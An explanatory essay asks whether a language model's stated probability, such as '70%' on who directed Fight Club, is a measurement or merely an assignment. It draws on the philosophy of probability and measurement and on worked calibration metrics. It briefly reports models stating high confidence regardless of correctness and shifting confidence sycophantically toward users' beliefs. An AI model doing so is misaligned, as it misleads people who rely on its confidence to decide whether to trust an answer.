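# What an AI Model's Stated Probability Means: Assignment or Measurement

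## What is the difference between assigning a probability and measuring one?

A stated probability is a probability or confidence level that a language model writes in its answer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot who directed *Fight Club* and how sure it is, and the chatbot replies "David Fincher, 70%". People use such figures to decide whether to check an answer, and automated systems use them to decide whether to act or stop. The figure would be like an instrument's reading if something in the model already had the value 70% and the written number depended on it. But the model may also write "70%" because its training favoured that figure after answers of this sort, or because the figure suits the person asking. Philosophers of probability and of measurement studied this difference long before language models existed, and their distinctions help turn it into a question that experiments can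 address.

### How a model comes to write a number

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces, for every token in its vocabulary, a probability that this token comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the *Fight Club* question to show how a model generates text. A program draws one token at random, weighted by the probabilities, perhaps "David". It adds "David" to the text and runs the network again, and this time it may draw "Fincher". The confidence figure is generated in the same way. When the text has reached the words "my confidence is", the network produces probabilities for the possible next tokens, including "70", "80" and "95", and the program draws one.

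When a model states a confidence of 70%, two different probabilities are involved. If the network gives the token "70" a probability of 0.4, then 0.4 is the probability that "70" comes next, while 70% is what the text says. The network's arithmetic doesn't force the 70% to match the 0.4 or any other probability in the network. The printed figure is also only one of several that the network could have produced. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to use the whole spread. The method takes the network's probabilities for the digits 0 to 9 at the place where the confidence figure goes, treats each digit as the middle of its tenth of the scale, and computes the weighted average. If the network gives 7 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.1, most runs will print 7, which stands for 0.75,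 but the average is 0.80.

Researchers usually get a confidence figure from a model in one of three ways. They can ask the model for one, which gives a stated probability. They can read a token probability from the network. In Keeling and Street's example, the prompt is the claim that Fincher directed *Fight Club* followed by "True or False?", and the figure is the probability of the token "True". They can also ask the same question many times and count the answers, which gives sampling agreement. If 40 of 100 runs name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, the figure for Fincher is 40%. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, of which 13 use agreement between runs, ten use token probabilities and four ask the model. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds hedging words to the comparison, since readers also infer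 confidence from words like "probably".

Token probability and sampling agreement are closely related. Over many runs, the share of answers naming Fincher approaches the total probability the network gives to all texts that name him. But "David Fincher", "Fincher" and "It was Fincher" are different texts, so the token probability of any one wording can fall well below the agreement between runs. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With 0.9 for "David" and 0.95 for "Fincher", it is about 0.86, and adding words cannot raise it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that token probability also depends on which tokens are counted and how length is allowed for. They also note that only token probability exists by construction, whereas a stated probability has to be elicited.

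By definition, none of these figures is the chance that the answer is right. A model that names the wrong director in all 100 runs has a sampling agreement of 100%. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) therefore distinguishes "uncertainty", the stability of a model's answers, from "confidence", the probability that a particular answer is correct. Researchers also disagree about which figure works best in practice. Studies comparing stated probabilities with token probabilities have reached opposite conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one does better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical.

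### Answer confidence and event probability

The 70% attached to Fincher's name is an answer confidence, a stated probability that the model's own answer is correct. A forecast such as "30% chance of rain in Oslo tomorrow" is an event probability, a stated probability that something in the world is or will be true. On a yes-or-no question, either can be converted into the other. For example, a model that is 70% confident in the answer "no rain" should give rain a probability of 30%.

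Some experiments collect both a probability and a confidence figure, and the confidence figure can have a less definite meaning than a probability of being right. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) prompts the model for the probability of an event and then for its confidence in that probability, on a scale from 0 to 1. For heads on a fair coin toss, sensible replies would be 0.5 and something close to 1. The toss will show whether the coin landed heads, but it is much less clear what would show that the confidence figure was too high.

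*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Each forecast gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, which had to sum to 1, and a separate overall confidence between 0 and 1. The paper treated this confidence as the model's overall assessment of itself, not as the probability that its chosen outcome was correct. A model could therefore give a home win a 45% probability, pick it as the most likely result and report a confidence of 0.8 without inconsistency.

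*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence in their answers more than 90% of the time under a simple prompt, whether the answers are right or wrong. One cause seems to be that the model is grading its own text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that, for one cluster of wrong answers, models' confidence was close to 0 when the user supplied the answer and as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's own. A model forecasting rain isn't grading its own answer, so these findings may not apply to the probabilities it gives for events.

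### Jaynes and Stevens on assigning and measuring

The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that people assign probabilities and measure frequencies. A frequency is a fact about the world, such as how many of 100 patients recovered, while a probability describes someone's incomplete information and changes when that information changes. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), Jaynes gives the example of ten trials in which the probability of eight or more successes is 0.46. If only three of the first six trials succeed, eight is out of reach and the probability falls to zero. Jaynes used the term "Mind Projection Fallacy" for treating a probability as a property of things, like mass or length. In *Some random observations* (1985), he predicted that future generations would find it strange that anyone had tied inference to frequencies in random experiments.

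Not everyone accepted this. The statisticians whom Jaynes attacked reserved probability for long-run frequencies, and some physicists take the probabilities of quantum theory to be real propensities in nature. The disagreement makes little difference to the *Fight Club* question, because either Fincher directed the film or someone else did, and the film has no 70% property to measure. The 70% can therefore only be an assignment if it is a claim about the film, though it might still be a measurement of the model, if the model has some inner state that the number tracks. Anyone with an answer key can also measure the share of correct answers among all those to which the model attaches 70%, since that share is a frequency.

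A famous definition of measurement would remove the difference between assigning a probability and measuring one. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured, and its members still disagreed after seven years. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded by defining measurement broadly as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Numbering football players qualifies, under the rule that no two players share a number. The sone scale of loudness, which Stevens had helped to create, also qualifies. It is based on listeners' judgements of how many times louder one tone is than another, and it is the more interesting precedent here because its raw data are people's reports of something only they can hear. But a model that followed the rule "write 70%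 after every question about films" would also be measuring under Stevens's definition.

Mari (1997), in *The role of determination and assignment in measurement*, objected that if any rule will do, the results may reflect the measurer's view and not necessarily the thing measured. In Mari's example, a football coach assigns the number 9 by giving it to a player, and determines it by reading it off the player's shirt during a match. The two operations look the same on paper because each links a player to a number. Mari concluded that real measurement involves both, since an instrument interacts with the thing and ends up in some state, and a convention then assigns a symbol to that state. On this account, "assignment or measurement" is a slightly misleading choice, because a model's written 70% is an assignment either way, and the open question is whether the model's state determined it.

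The mathematical theory of measurement that developed after Stevens added the requirement that numbers mirror relations among the things measured, so that a longer rod gets a larger number than a shorter one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Measurement in Science*). Rizza (2025) states a strict version, in which a mapping h preserves a relation when things x and y stand in that relation if and only if the numbers h(x) and h(y) stand in the corresponding one. For stated probabilities, this means the model must give the higher number to the answer it is more confident in. To check that, a researcher needs a way to tell which answer that is without using the stated number.

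### Four tests of a measurement

Four tests follow from this literature, and a thermometer in a glass of water passes them all.

A quantity has to exist before it can be measured. Water has a temperature before anyone dips a thermometer in it. For the 70% to be a measurement, something in the model must have a definite value before anyone asks for a number. That could be a token probability, a pattern in the network's internal activations, or a credence (a degree of belief in a proposition).

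A stated probability measures a quantity inside the model only if the number depends causally on that quantity. A mercury thermometer measures the temperature of water because warmer water makes the mercury expand. A picture of a thermometer showing 20 degrees is correct in a 20-degree room, but it doesn't measure the temperature, because it would show 20 in a colder room too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who defined a psychological test as valid if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the outcome. To check for this dependence in a model, a researcher would have to alter the internal quantity and see whether the written number changes.

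A measured number has to stay the same when irrelevant conditions change. A thermometer gives the same reading whether or not its owner hopes for warm water. Mari similarly asks for a standard and a comparison that do not depend on any particular measurer. A stated probability should stay the same when the question is reworded or the user hints at a preferred answer, but it should change with new evidence. The stability need not be perfect. A metal ruler expands in the heat, and engineers correct for it. A bias in stated probabilities would be just as tolerable if researchers knew its size and cause.

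Measurement also requires knowing what kind of scale the numbers are on. Equal steps in degrees Celsius mean equal differences in temperature, but water at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as water at 30, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Stevens classed scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as the scale of mineral hardness, gives only an order, so any change that keeps the order loses nothing. Probabilities are at the other extreme, on what Stevens later named an absolute scale, where any change loses information and a stated 0.7 has to mean a probability of 0.7. A model's 70% might be merely ordinal, in which case it indicates only that the model is more confident than when it says 60%.

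Some AI systems of the 1980s attached "confidence factors" from 0 to 100 to their conclusions. Dan Shafer, whose 1989 account of these systems Jaynes criticises, insisted that the factors were not probabilities. Shafer listed three popular rules for combining the factors of two claims into one for both together: take the smaller, multiply them, or average them. For factors of 80 and 50, these rules give 50, 40 and 65. A program called GURU let users choose among seven rules. Jaynes used a theorem of Richard Cox to argue that any rule not equivalent to the product rule of probability theory leads to contradictions once more than two claims are involved. The product rule also requires the confidence in one claim given that the other is true, which none of the popular rules took into account.

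### Three readings of the 70%

The most natural reading of the 70% is that it reports the model's credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) takes the related view that answer confidence is the model's description of its own expected behaviour. Some evidence favours the credence reading for strong models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) collected many responses from a model about the same case and inferred the single underlying belief that best accounted for them. It then tried to predict the model's other outputs from one stated probability alone. For the best models, that probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of responses, and for weak models considerably less. However, the inferred belief is a variable in a statistical model of outputs, and a consistent habit of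 answering could produce the same pattern.

The 70% can also be read as the output of a trained policy, a learned rule for turning a prompt into a response. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an early example, in which Stephanie Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2022 to append a probability to each of its answers. The training target was the model's accuracy over a group of similar questions. If such a model had answered seven in ten film questions correctly, its target for every film question in the group, including the one about Fincher, would have been 70%. The number would be useful, and it would have come from the trainers' records.

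The 70% may also be a social signal, adjusted to suit the listener. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe how training on human feedback can make models sycophantic, so that their confidence shifts to agree with the user's beliefs. People have a similar problem. The forum post *What's this probability you're reporting?* describes a hypothetical speaker who announces "I assign 90% probability to X" and, when challenged, says this was only what "my model" implied. According to the post, there is no clear quantity that such a number could refer to.

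These readings can all be true of the same number. Training fixes some function f so that r = f(q, a), where q is the internal quantity, a is the audience and wording, and r is the stated probability. If q is 0.6 and the model writes 70% for a neutral user but 85% for a user who has already named Fincher, the number carries information about q, follows a trained policy, and shifts towards the user's view. A trained response can still be a measurement, just as a thermometer still responds to heat although a factory marked the degrees on its glass. The stated probability would not be a measurement if f returned the same figure whatever q was, or if a affected the result so much that nobody could recover q from it. Experimenters can find out how much q and a each contribute by changing q while holding the prompt fixed, then changing the prompt while holding q fixed.

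### Checking stated probabilities against outcomes

Researchers can also test a model's stated probabilities without examining its inner workings, by comparing the probability it gives each answer with whether that answer is right. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% are true, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is a separate property: how well the probabilities separate true claims from false ones.

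Three imaginary models give the same ten answers but state different probabilities for them. All of the first five answers are correct and two of the last five are, so seven are correct in total.

| Model | Stated on first five (5 correct) | Stated on last five (2 correct) | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| B | 100% | 40% | 0 | 0.86 |
| C | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |

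Researchers calculate the expected calibration error by sorting the answers into bins by stated probability and finding the gap between average stated probability and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Model A's answers at 90% were all correct, a gap of 0.10. Its answers at 70% were correct 40% of the time, a gap of 0.30. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20.

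AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A's seven correct and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The five correct answers at 90% have higher numbers than all three wrong ones, which makes 15 pairs, and the two correct answers at 70% tie with all three, which makes six. The AUROC is therefore (15 + 3) / 21, or about 0.86. A value of 0.5 means the numbers separate correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

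Model B has the same AUROC as Model A because it puts the answers in the same order. In Stevens's terms, AUROC needs only an ordinal scale, while calibration tests the absolute scale. A number can therefore flag doubtful answers very well and still be wrong as a probability. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a real case, comparing a model's stated probability on a set of forecasting questions with the output of a probe, a small classifier trained to read the model's internal activations. The AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.758 for the stated probability and 0.756 for the probe, but the expected calibration error was 0.093 for the stated probability and 0.044 for the probe. Most of that difference came from stated probabilities above 50%, which were too high.

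The expected calibration error depends on how the answers are binned. If all ten of Model A's answers go into one bin, the average stated probability is 80% and the accuracy is 70%, so the error falls from 0.20 to 0.10 though no answer has changed. A model can also achieve perfect calibration by stating its overall accuracy every time, as Model C does on these ten answers. Because Model C's figure is the same for every answer, it fails the test of causal dependence for any quantity that varies from one answer to the next. Lin and colleagues, quoted by Keeling and Street, noted a similar gap between calibration and honesty, since a model could be well calibrated simply by imitating a person who is.

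## What does a person's stated probability report?

People who doubt a model's stated 70% often do so because humans, by contrast, seem to have a degree of belief, or credence, before they put it into words. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have argued for a century over whether people's probabilities work like that. They disagree about what a credence is, how anyone could find out its value, and what a speaker asserts by saying "there is a 30% chance of rain".

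### Bets as a measuring instrument

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a few years later, independently proposed finding a person's degree of belief from the odds at which they would bet. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if it rains in Oslo tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. Nora would buy the ticket at any price below $3 and sell it at any price above $3. At $3 she sees no advantage either way. If p is her degree of belief in rain, buying at $3 offers her a gain of $7 with weight p and a loss of $3 with weight 1 − p. These balance when 7p = 3(1 − p), so p = 0.3, the price divided by the payout. In de Finetti's version, Nora names the price and an opponent then chooses whether she buys or sells, which discourages her from naming a price that is too high or too low.

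The method also works without money. In one of Ramsey's examples, a walker at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who would know. The more confident the walker is, the shorter the detour they would make to ask. If taking the wrong road would waste an hour and the walker would spend at most 15 minutes on the detour, their degree of belief that the road is wrong is 15/60, or 0.25, and their degree of belief that it is right is 0.75.

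However, betting prices can be inaccurate measures of belief, and risk aversion is the best-known reason. Suppose Nora has $100, her degree of belief in rain is exactly 0.5, and her satisfaction grows with the square root of her wealth, so each extra dollar matters less to her. She would pay at most $43.75 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and she would not sell one for less than $56.25. An observer who divided price by payout would infer a probability of about 44% from her buying price and 56% from her selling price. With a $1 ticket, both prices would be within a tenth of a cent of 50 cents, but Nora has little reason to think hard about a $1 bet, so her answers may be careless.

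A bet can also disturb what it is meant to measure. Ramsey compared the problem to measuring an electric field by putting a charge into it, which may rearrange the field. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that a person's degree of belief in a proposition can differ from their degree of belief that it would be true if the bet went ahead. Nora may be 90% sure that she will sleep well tonight, but expect to lie awake if she had $10,000 riding on it. Even if she doesn't mind risk, the price she offers for the bet reflects how likely she thinks she is to sleep well with the money at stake.

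Ramsey expected only rough results from his theory. Bradley (2004) recounts in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that he left its details unfinished because supplying them would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

De Finetti wrote of an "operational definition" of probability, and many philosophers took this literally, to mean that a person's probability is the price at which they would bet. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that de Finetti meant a way of measuring opinions that exist before the bet. De Finetti worried that people value money unevenly, that they may not care about their bets, and that an opponent gives them reasons to hide their real opinions. These worries make sense only if the price can differ from the person's opinion. De Finetti later replaced the opponent with a penalty based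 on the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, and Berkovitz finds no sign that de Finetti thought this changed what probability was.

But Berkovitz also points out that a bet may concern a proposition the person has never thought about, and that there are probably a great many of these. The invitation to bet then prompts the person to weigh what they know and arrive at a number. The price they give can't measure a credence they had before the question, because they didn't have one.

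### What Savage's theorem proves

The American statistician L. J. Savage extended the method from bets to choices in general. In *Savage's Omelet*, Jeffrey (2022) retells the standard example. Five good eggs are in a bowl and a sixth, which may be rotten, is still in its shell. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. These three options are acts, the egg's two possible conditions (good or rotten) are states of the world, and each act has an outcome in each state. For instance, breaking a rotten egg into the bowl ruins the omelet, while using the saucer leaves an extra dish to wash.

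Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, along with a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility under these functions. Suppose the cook would rather win $10 if the egg is good than win $10 if a roulette ball lands in one of 87 slots out of 100, but would prefer the roulette bet with 89 slots. If the cook regards all the slots as equally likely, the cook's probability that the egg is good lies between 0.87 and 0.89, and a wheel with more slots could narrow the range further. Both bets in each comparison offer the same prize, so the cook's attitude to money can't distort the result the way Nora's distorted her prices. In the preface to *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) still called personal probability the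 best key yet known to the subject.

Real people often break the axioms. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse, so no probability function fits both. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that we therefore cannot use theorems like Savage's to determine real people's degrees of belief.

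Even if a person's choices satisfied the axioms perfectly, the theorem would show only that the person chooses as if maximising expected utility with a particular probability function, not that they have those probabilities. A printed table of Nora's choices between every pair of acts would satisfy the axioms as well as she does, even though a table has no expectations about rain.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a related objection in 2000. On a belief scale from 1 to 10, where b = 9p + 1, Nora's 0.3 for rain becomes 3.7 and her 0.7 for dry weather becomes 7.3, and the two add up to 11. These numbers are not probabilities, but someone who converted them back before weighing outcomes would make all the same choices, so choices alone cannot settle which scale describes the mind. *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses whether such alternatives are different psychological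 models or only different notations for one. Zynda's scale seems to be only a different notation, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. If so, anyone who thinks credences are real must say what the two notations have in common.

### Mental state or summary of behaviour

Behaviourists can avoid that question. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defines behaviourism as the view that beliefs and preferences in social science are constructs that redescribe what people do. Mentalists hold that these states are as real as electrons. A behaviourist would read "Nora's credence in rain is 0.3" as a summary of a pattern in her choices, while a mentalist would read it as a description of a state that helps to explain them.

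Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong form of behaviourism in *The case for mindless economics* (2008). They held that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories predicting the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about more than its evidence, as when archaeologists dig up pots and theorise about the people who used them. Dietrich and List also see no principled reason to exclude other evidence, such as what people say. A mentalist doesn't have to find credences in the brain either, since psychological explanations can be correct at their own level.

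The archaeological comparison shows less than it may seem to, because everyone agrees that the people who made the pots existed, while it is disputed whether anything in a person's head has the value 0.3. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek gave a stronger argument in 2007. They imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences, and so would not choose one bet over another, but who could surely think rain likelier than snow. Some philosophers still defend preference-based accounts against such cases. The two readings also differ on what to say when a person's words and bets conflict. If Nora says "30%" but bets as though rain were 60% likely, a mentalist can ask which of the two misrepresents her belief, while a strict behaviourist can say only that two pieces of her behaviour don't match.

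Mentalists need not think that a belief is a number. In *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, Schwarz notes that a scale from 0 to 100 or a logarithmic scale would serve as well as one from 0 to 1. Schwarz favours the view that credences measure comparative confidence. Miriam Bowen defended this view at length in 2026. The view starts from the relation "more confident than". If a person's comparisons satisfy certain conditions, exactly one probability function represents them.

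A person's comparisons are often too sparse to determine an exact probability. Nora may be more confident that it will rain than that two coin tosses will both land heads (25%), but less confident than that a die will land on one or two (about 33%). If she has no view about anything in between, 27% fits her beliefs as well as 31% does. When she says "30%", she is choosing a round number from the range her beliefs support.

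### What "30%" asserts

When Nora says "there is a 30% chance of rain", she seems to be talking about the weather rather than reporting that her credence in rain is 0.3. If her neighbour Per says 75%, they seem to disagree, yet both could be right if each were only reporting their own credence.

*Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) defends the view that a credence is a thought about evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. Nora's credence of 0.3 would then be something like the belief that the evidence supports rain to degree 0.3. The view can easily account for complicated opinions, such as the thought that a package is 50% likely to have arrived if the postman is twice as likely to be back from holiday as the post office is to have lost the package. It may also explain why nobody should be 75% confident both that it will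 rain and that it won't, since the two thoughts would contradict each other.

The best-known objection is the inscrutable evidence argument, which Lennertz takes from Jason Konek. Amy knows that her package arrived if and only if the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 ends in 1 or 3. She knows that a large prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't worked out which. It seems reasonable for her to be 50% confident that the package came. But she doesn't believe that her evidence supports this to degree 0.5. Her evidence settles the answer by arithmetic, so she believes that the degree of support is either 0 or 1. (It is 1. The last digits of powers of two repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, and this exponent leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the power ends in 2 and the prime in 1.)

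Lennertz replies that Amy accepts the figure of 50% without believing it. To accept a claim is to rely on it for some purpose, as an engineer might use Newton's laws while thinking Einstein's more accurate. In another of Lennertz's examples, a diner keeps recalculating a tip and alternates between $45 and $55. Her parking is about to run out, so she settles on $50, though she is sure it is wrong. On this view, Amy accepts 50% in the same way. Lennertz leaves open whether such an acceptance counts as a credence but leans towards saying that it doesn't. If it doesn't, Amy has no credence of 0.5, even though she would say "50%" and bet at even odds.

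That is a lot to accept to save the theory. De Finetti would have seen nothing unusual in Amy's case. In the preface that Bayesian Spectacles quotes in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he included in ordinary uncertainty our ignorance of things we could compute but won't make the effort to. Still, people do sometimes adopt a number because a decision requires one, as Lennertz describes, and a listener can't tell from the words "fifty-fifty" whether the speaker believes the figure or has only settled on it.

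Ray Buchanan and Sinan Dogramaci (2026) also analyse credences as beliefs about probability, but they don't tie the belief to the believer's own evidence. As Schwarz explains their proposal, "the probability of rain is 0.3" is true or false only relative to the evidence of whoever assesses it. Schwarz objects that we can imagine someone who accepts bets on a proposition and claims to be confident of it, yet judges that the evidence is against it. Such a person may be irrational, but the description makes sense, which it wouldn't if credence meant belief about evidence. Schwarz suggests a repair in which the sentence is true relative to a probability function instead of a body of evidence. But then believing that the probability is 0.3 may just be having a credence of 0.3, which would make the analysis circular.

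In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Sarah Moss treats the content of a statement as a set of probability spaces, each standing for a possible state of opinion, rather than as a way the world might be, which is the usual view. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* defines the content of "the probability that P is .6" as the set of all probability functions μ with μ(P) = 0.6. A speaker who says this expresses a credence directly and asks listeners to share it, without describing anyone's mind or evidence. This explains how Nora and Per disagree, since no probability function gives rain both 0.3 and 0.75. MacFarlane, who has defended a related view, agrees that such contents classify states of information and not states of the world. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that the spaces are a theorist's device, which speakers don't have to grasp. Moss had already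 argued in *Epistemology Formalized* (2013) that credences can amount to knowledge, so expressing one can be more than venting a feeling.

On Moss's account, a sincere "30%" depends on the speaker's credence without describing it, much as "ouch" depends on pain. That dependence is what matters for measurement, and an expression can have it just as a report can. But Moss's account, like its rivals, concerns what the speaker thinks when speaking and leaves open how long the speaker has thought it.

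### Probabilities made when someone asks

Psychologists have found that people's answers depend partly on how they are asked. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Those participants were estimating a quantity, but Tversky and Derek Koehler found a comparable effect for probabilities in *Support Theory* (1994). On average, students put the chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, for a total of 73%.

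In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied older Americans' answers to survey questions about probability. Most answers were multiples of five, and many were exactly 50. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that some people who answer "50" mean that they have no idea.

Perhaps people have a fixed credence and the wording of the question distorts their report of it. That could explain some of these results without supposing that people construct a probability when asked. It fits rounding well. It fits the causes of death less well, because there is no more reason to treat 58% as the undistorted figure than 73%. More probably, the students recalled what they could when asked, and the longer list helped them recall more.

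A probability that someone constructs when asked can still carry information. Michael Hurd and Kathleen McGarry reported in 2002 that, in a large American panel, people who survived had given themselves chances of survival about 50% higher than those given by people who died. The respondents may never have put a figure on their survival before the interview, but they knew about their illnesses and their parents' ages at death, and their answers depended on that knowledge. A person may have a standing disposition to answer about 30% when asked about rain, even without having a figure in mind beforehand. The figure measures that disposition to the extent that different wordings of the question produce the same figure. When one wording produces 58% and another 73%, there is no single value to measure.

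### Whether the contrast with a model survives

Even if people also make up their probabilities partly on request, that alone doesn't show that they differ from language models only in degree and in how well researchers can check them. Suppose Nora looks at the clouds and says "30%", while an actor says "30%" because it is in the script. Both gave the figure on cue, but only Nora's depended on an opinion about the weather that she formed by looking. To show that a model differs from Nora only in degree, researchers would have to show that it has something like beliefs from which to construct its answer.

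People often give useful probabilities that they worked out only when asked and that another wording would have changed somewhat, so neither feature is a reason to dismiss a model's 70%. A critic would have to argue that the figure depends on too little besides the wording.

Comparing answers to the two wordings is easier with a model than with a person. Someone who has just put natural causes at 58% will remember it when the longer question comes, so psychologists often give the two wordings to different groups and compare averages. A researcher can give both to the same model as often as needed, each time with no trace of the other. But a model's bet is harder to interpret than Nora's, because she wants to keep her money and it is much less clear what a model would lose by naming the wrong price.

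## Does a language model have degrees of belief to report?

Researchers who test language models often write that a model is 75% confident in an answer. Keeling and Street concluded that researchers mean such statements literally, as claims about the model's degrees of belief, or credences. They found it plausible that models have credences, though the evidence was inconclusive. They also warned that the usual techniques for measuring a model's credences might fail to track them even if it had them.

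### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

When researchers talk about a model's confidence, they might mean its token probabilities. Keeling and Street reject this reading because researchers also describe models as confident about who directed a film, not only about which word comes next. Researchers might also mean only that they can extract a useful number from the model. An engineer who wants to flag doubtful answers needs a calibrated figure and doesn't need the model to believe anything. But many researchers want more than a useful number. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they hoped to train honest systems, which would "accurately and faithfully evaluate their level of confidence". Such honesty requires the systems to have some level of confidence to evaluate.

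This argument concerns what researchers intend, and they could be speaking literally but still be wrong, as chemists once were about phlogiston. If models have no credences, every literal statement about a model's credence is false. On Keeling and Street's reading, a stated 70% is a true report only if the model has a degree of belief of 0.7 that helps to cause its behaviour, and this is the same kind of mental state that people have. The state could exist in silicon instead of neurons, but it would need to have the same function.

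A model's own reports are poor evidence that it has degrees of belief. Developers train models to write as people do, and people talk about how sure they are, so a model would probably produce these reports whether or not it had degrees of belief. Keeling and Street see more promise in asking what best explains a model's abilities. For example, a model can move around a simulated environment using commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about where things are would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes can also use a network's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street reply that the activations might reflect something other than belief, such as desires that happen to be stronger for true statements. Even a belief-like state might only mark a statement as true or false,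 without degrees.

They took a more permissive view a year later. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), written with Grzankowski and Shevlin, they argued that because people routinely attribute beliefs to models, there is some reason to think models have them, if "belief" is understood in an undemanding way. That may be enough to support the claim that a model believes Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but it gives much less support to the claim that the model believes it to degree 0.7 and not 0.8.

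### Random draws and temperature

Keeling and Street's first objection to stated probabilities is that they are sampled at random. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7, but has a 40% chance of stating "70", a 35% chance of stating "80" and a 25% chance of stating "60". It will misreport its credence in 60% of runs. They conclude that a single stated figure cannot directly indicate a credence.

However, this shows only that one reading is noisy. A bathroom scale whose readings vary by a kilogram still measures weight, and its owner can average several of them. Similarly, Keeling and Street think that if a model gives 95% most often in 100 runs, and nearly all its other answers lie between 93% and 97%, one could plausibly infer that it is about 95% sure. It is harder to tell whether the centre of that spread depends on a credence at all.

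Repeated runs have a problem of their own, because the person running the model can change how much the answers vary. The network first gives each token k a score x_k, which can be any number. The program then turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T:

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ_i e^(x_i/T)

Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. Suppose the question is "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and, at a temperature of 1, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No".

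| Temperature | Odds of "Yes" to "No" | Expected share of runs answering "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The network and its scores are the same in all three rows. If a credence belongs to the model, it can't rise from 0.67 to 0.94 because a user changed a setting. Other settings, such as the threshold in top-p sampling, cause the same problem. In top-p sampling, the program draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities together pass the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, only "Yes" would remain, and the model would appear certain.

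Keeling and Street propose fixing the temperature at the value developers used in training, usually 1, and setting the top-p threshold to 1 so no token drops out. The program then draws from the probabilities the network learned, which gives 80% in the example. This choice is principled, but it is easier to defend for a network trained only to predict text than for a chatbot. Developers train chatbots further to write answers that people rate highly, so a chatbot's token probabilities are no longer simply estimates of which word comes next.

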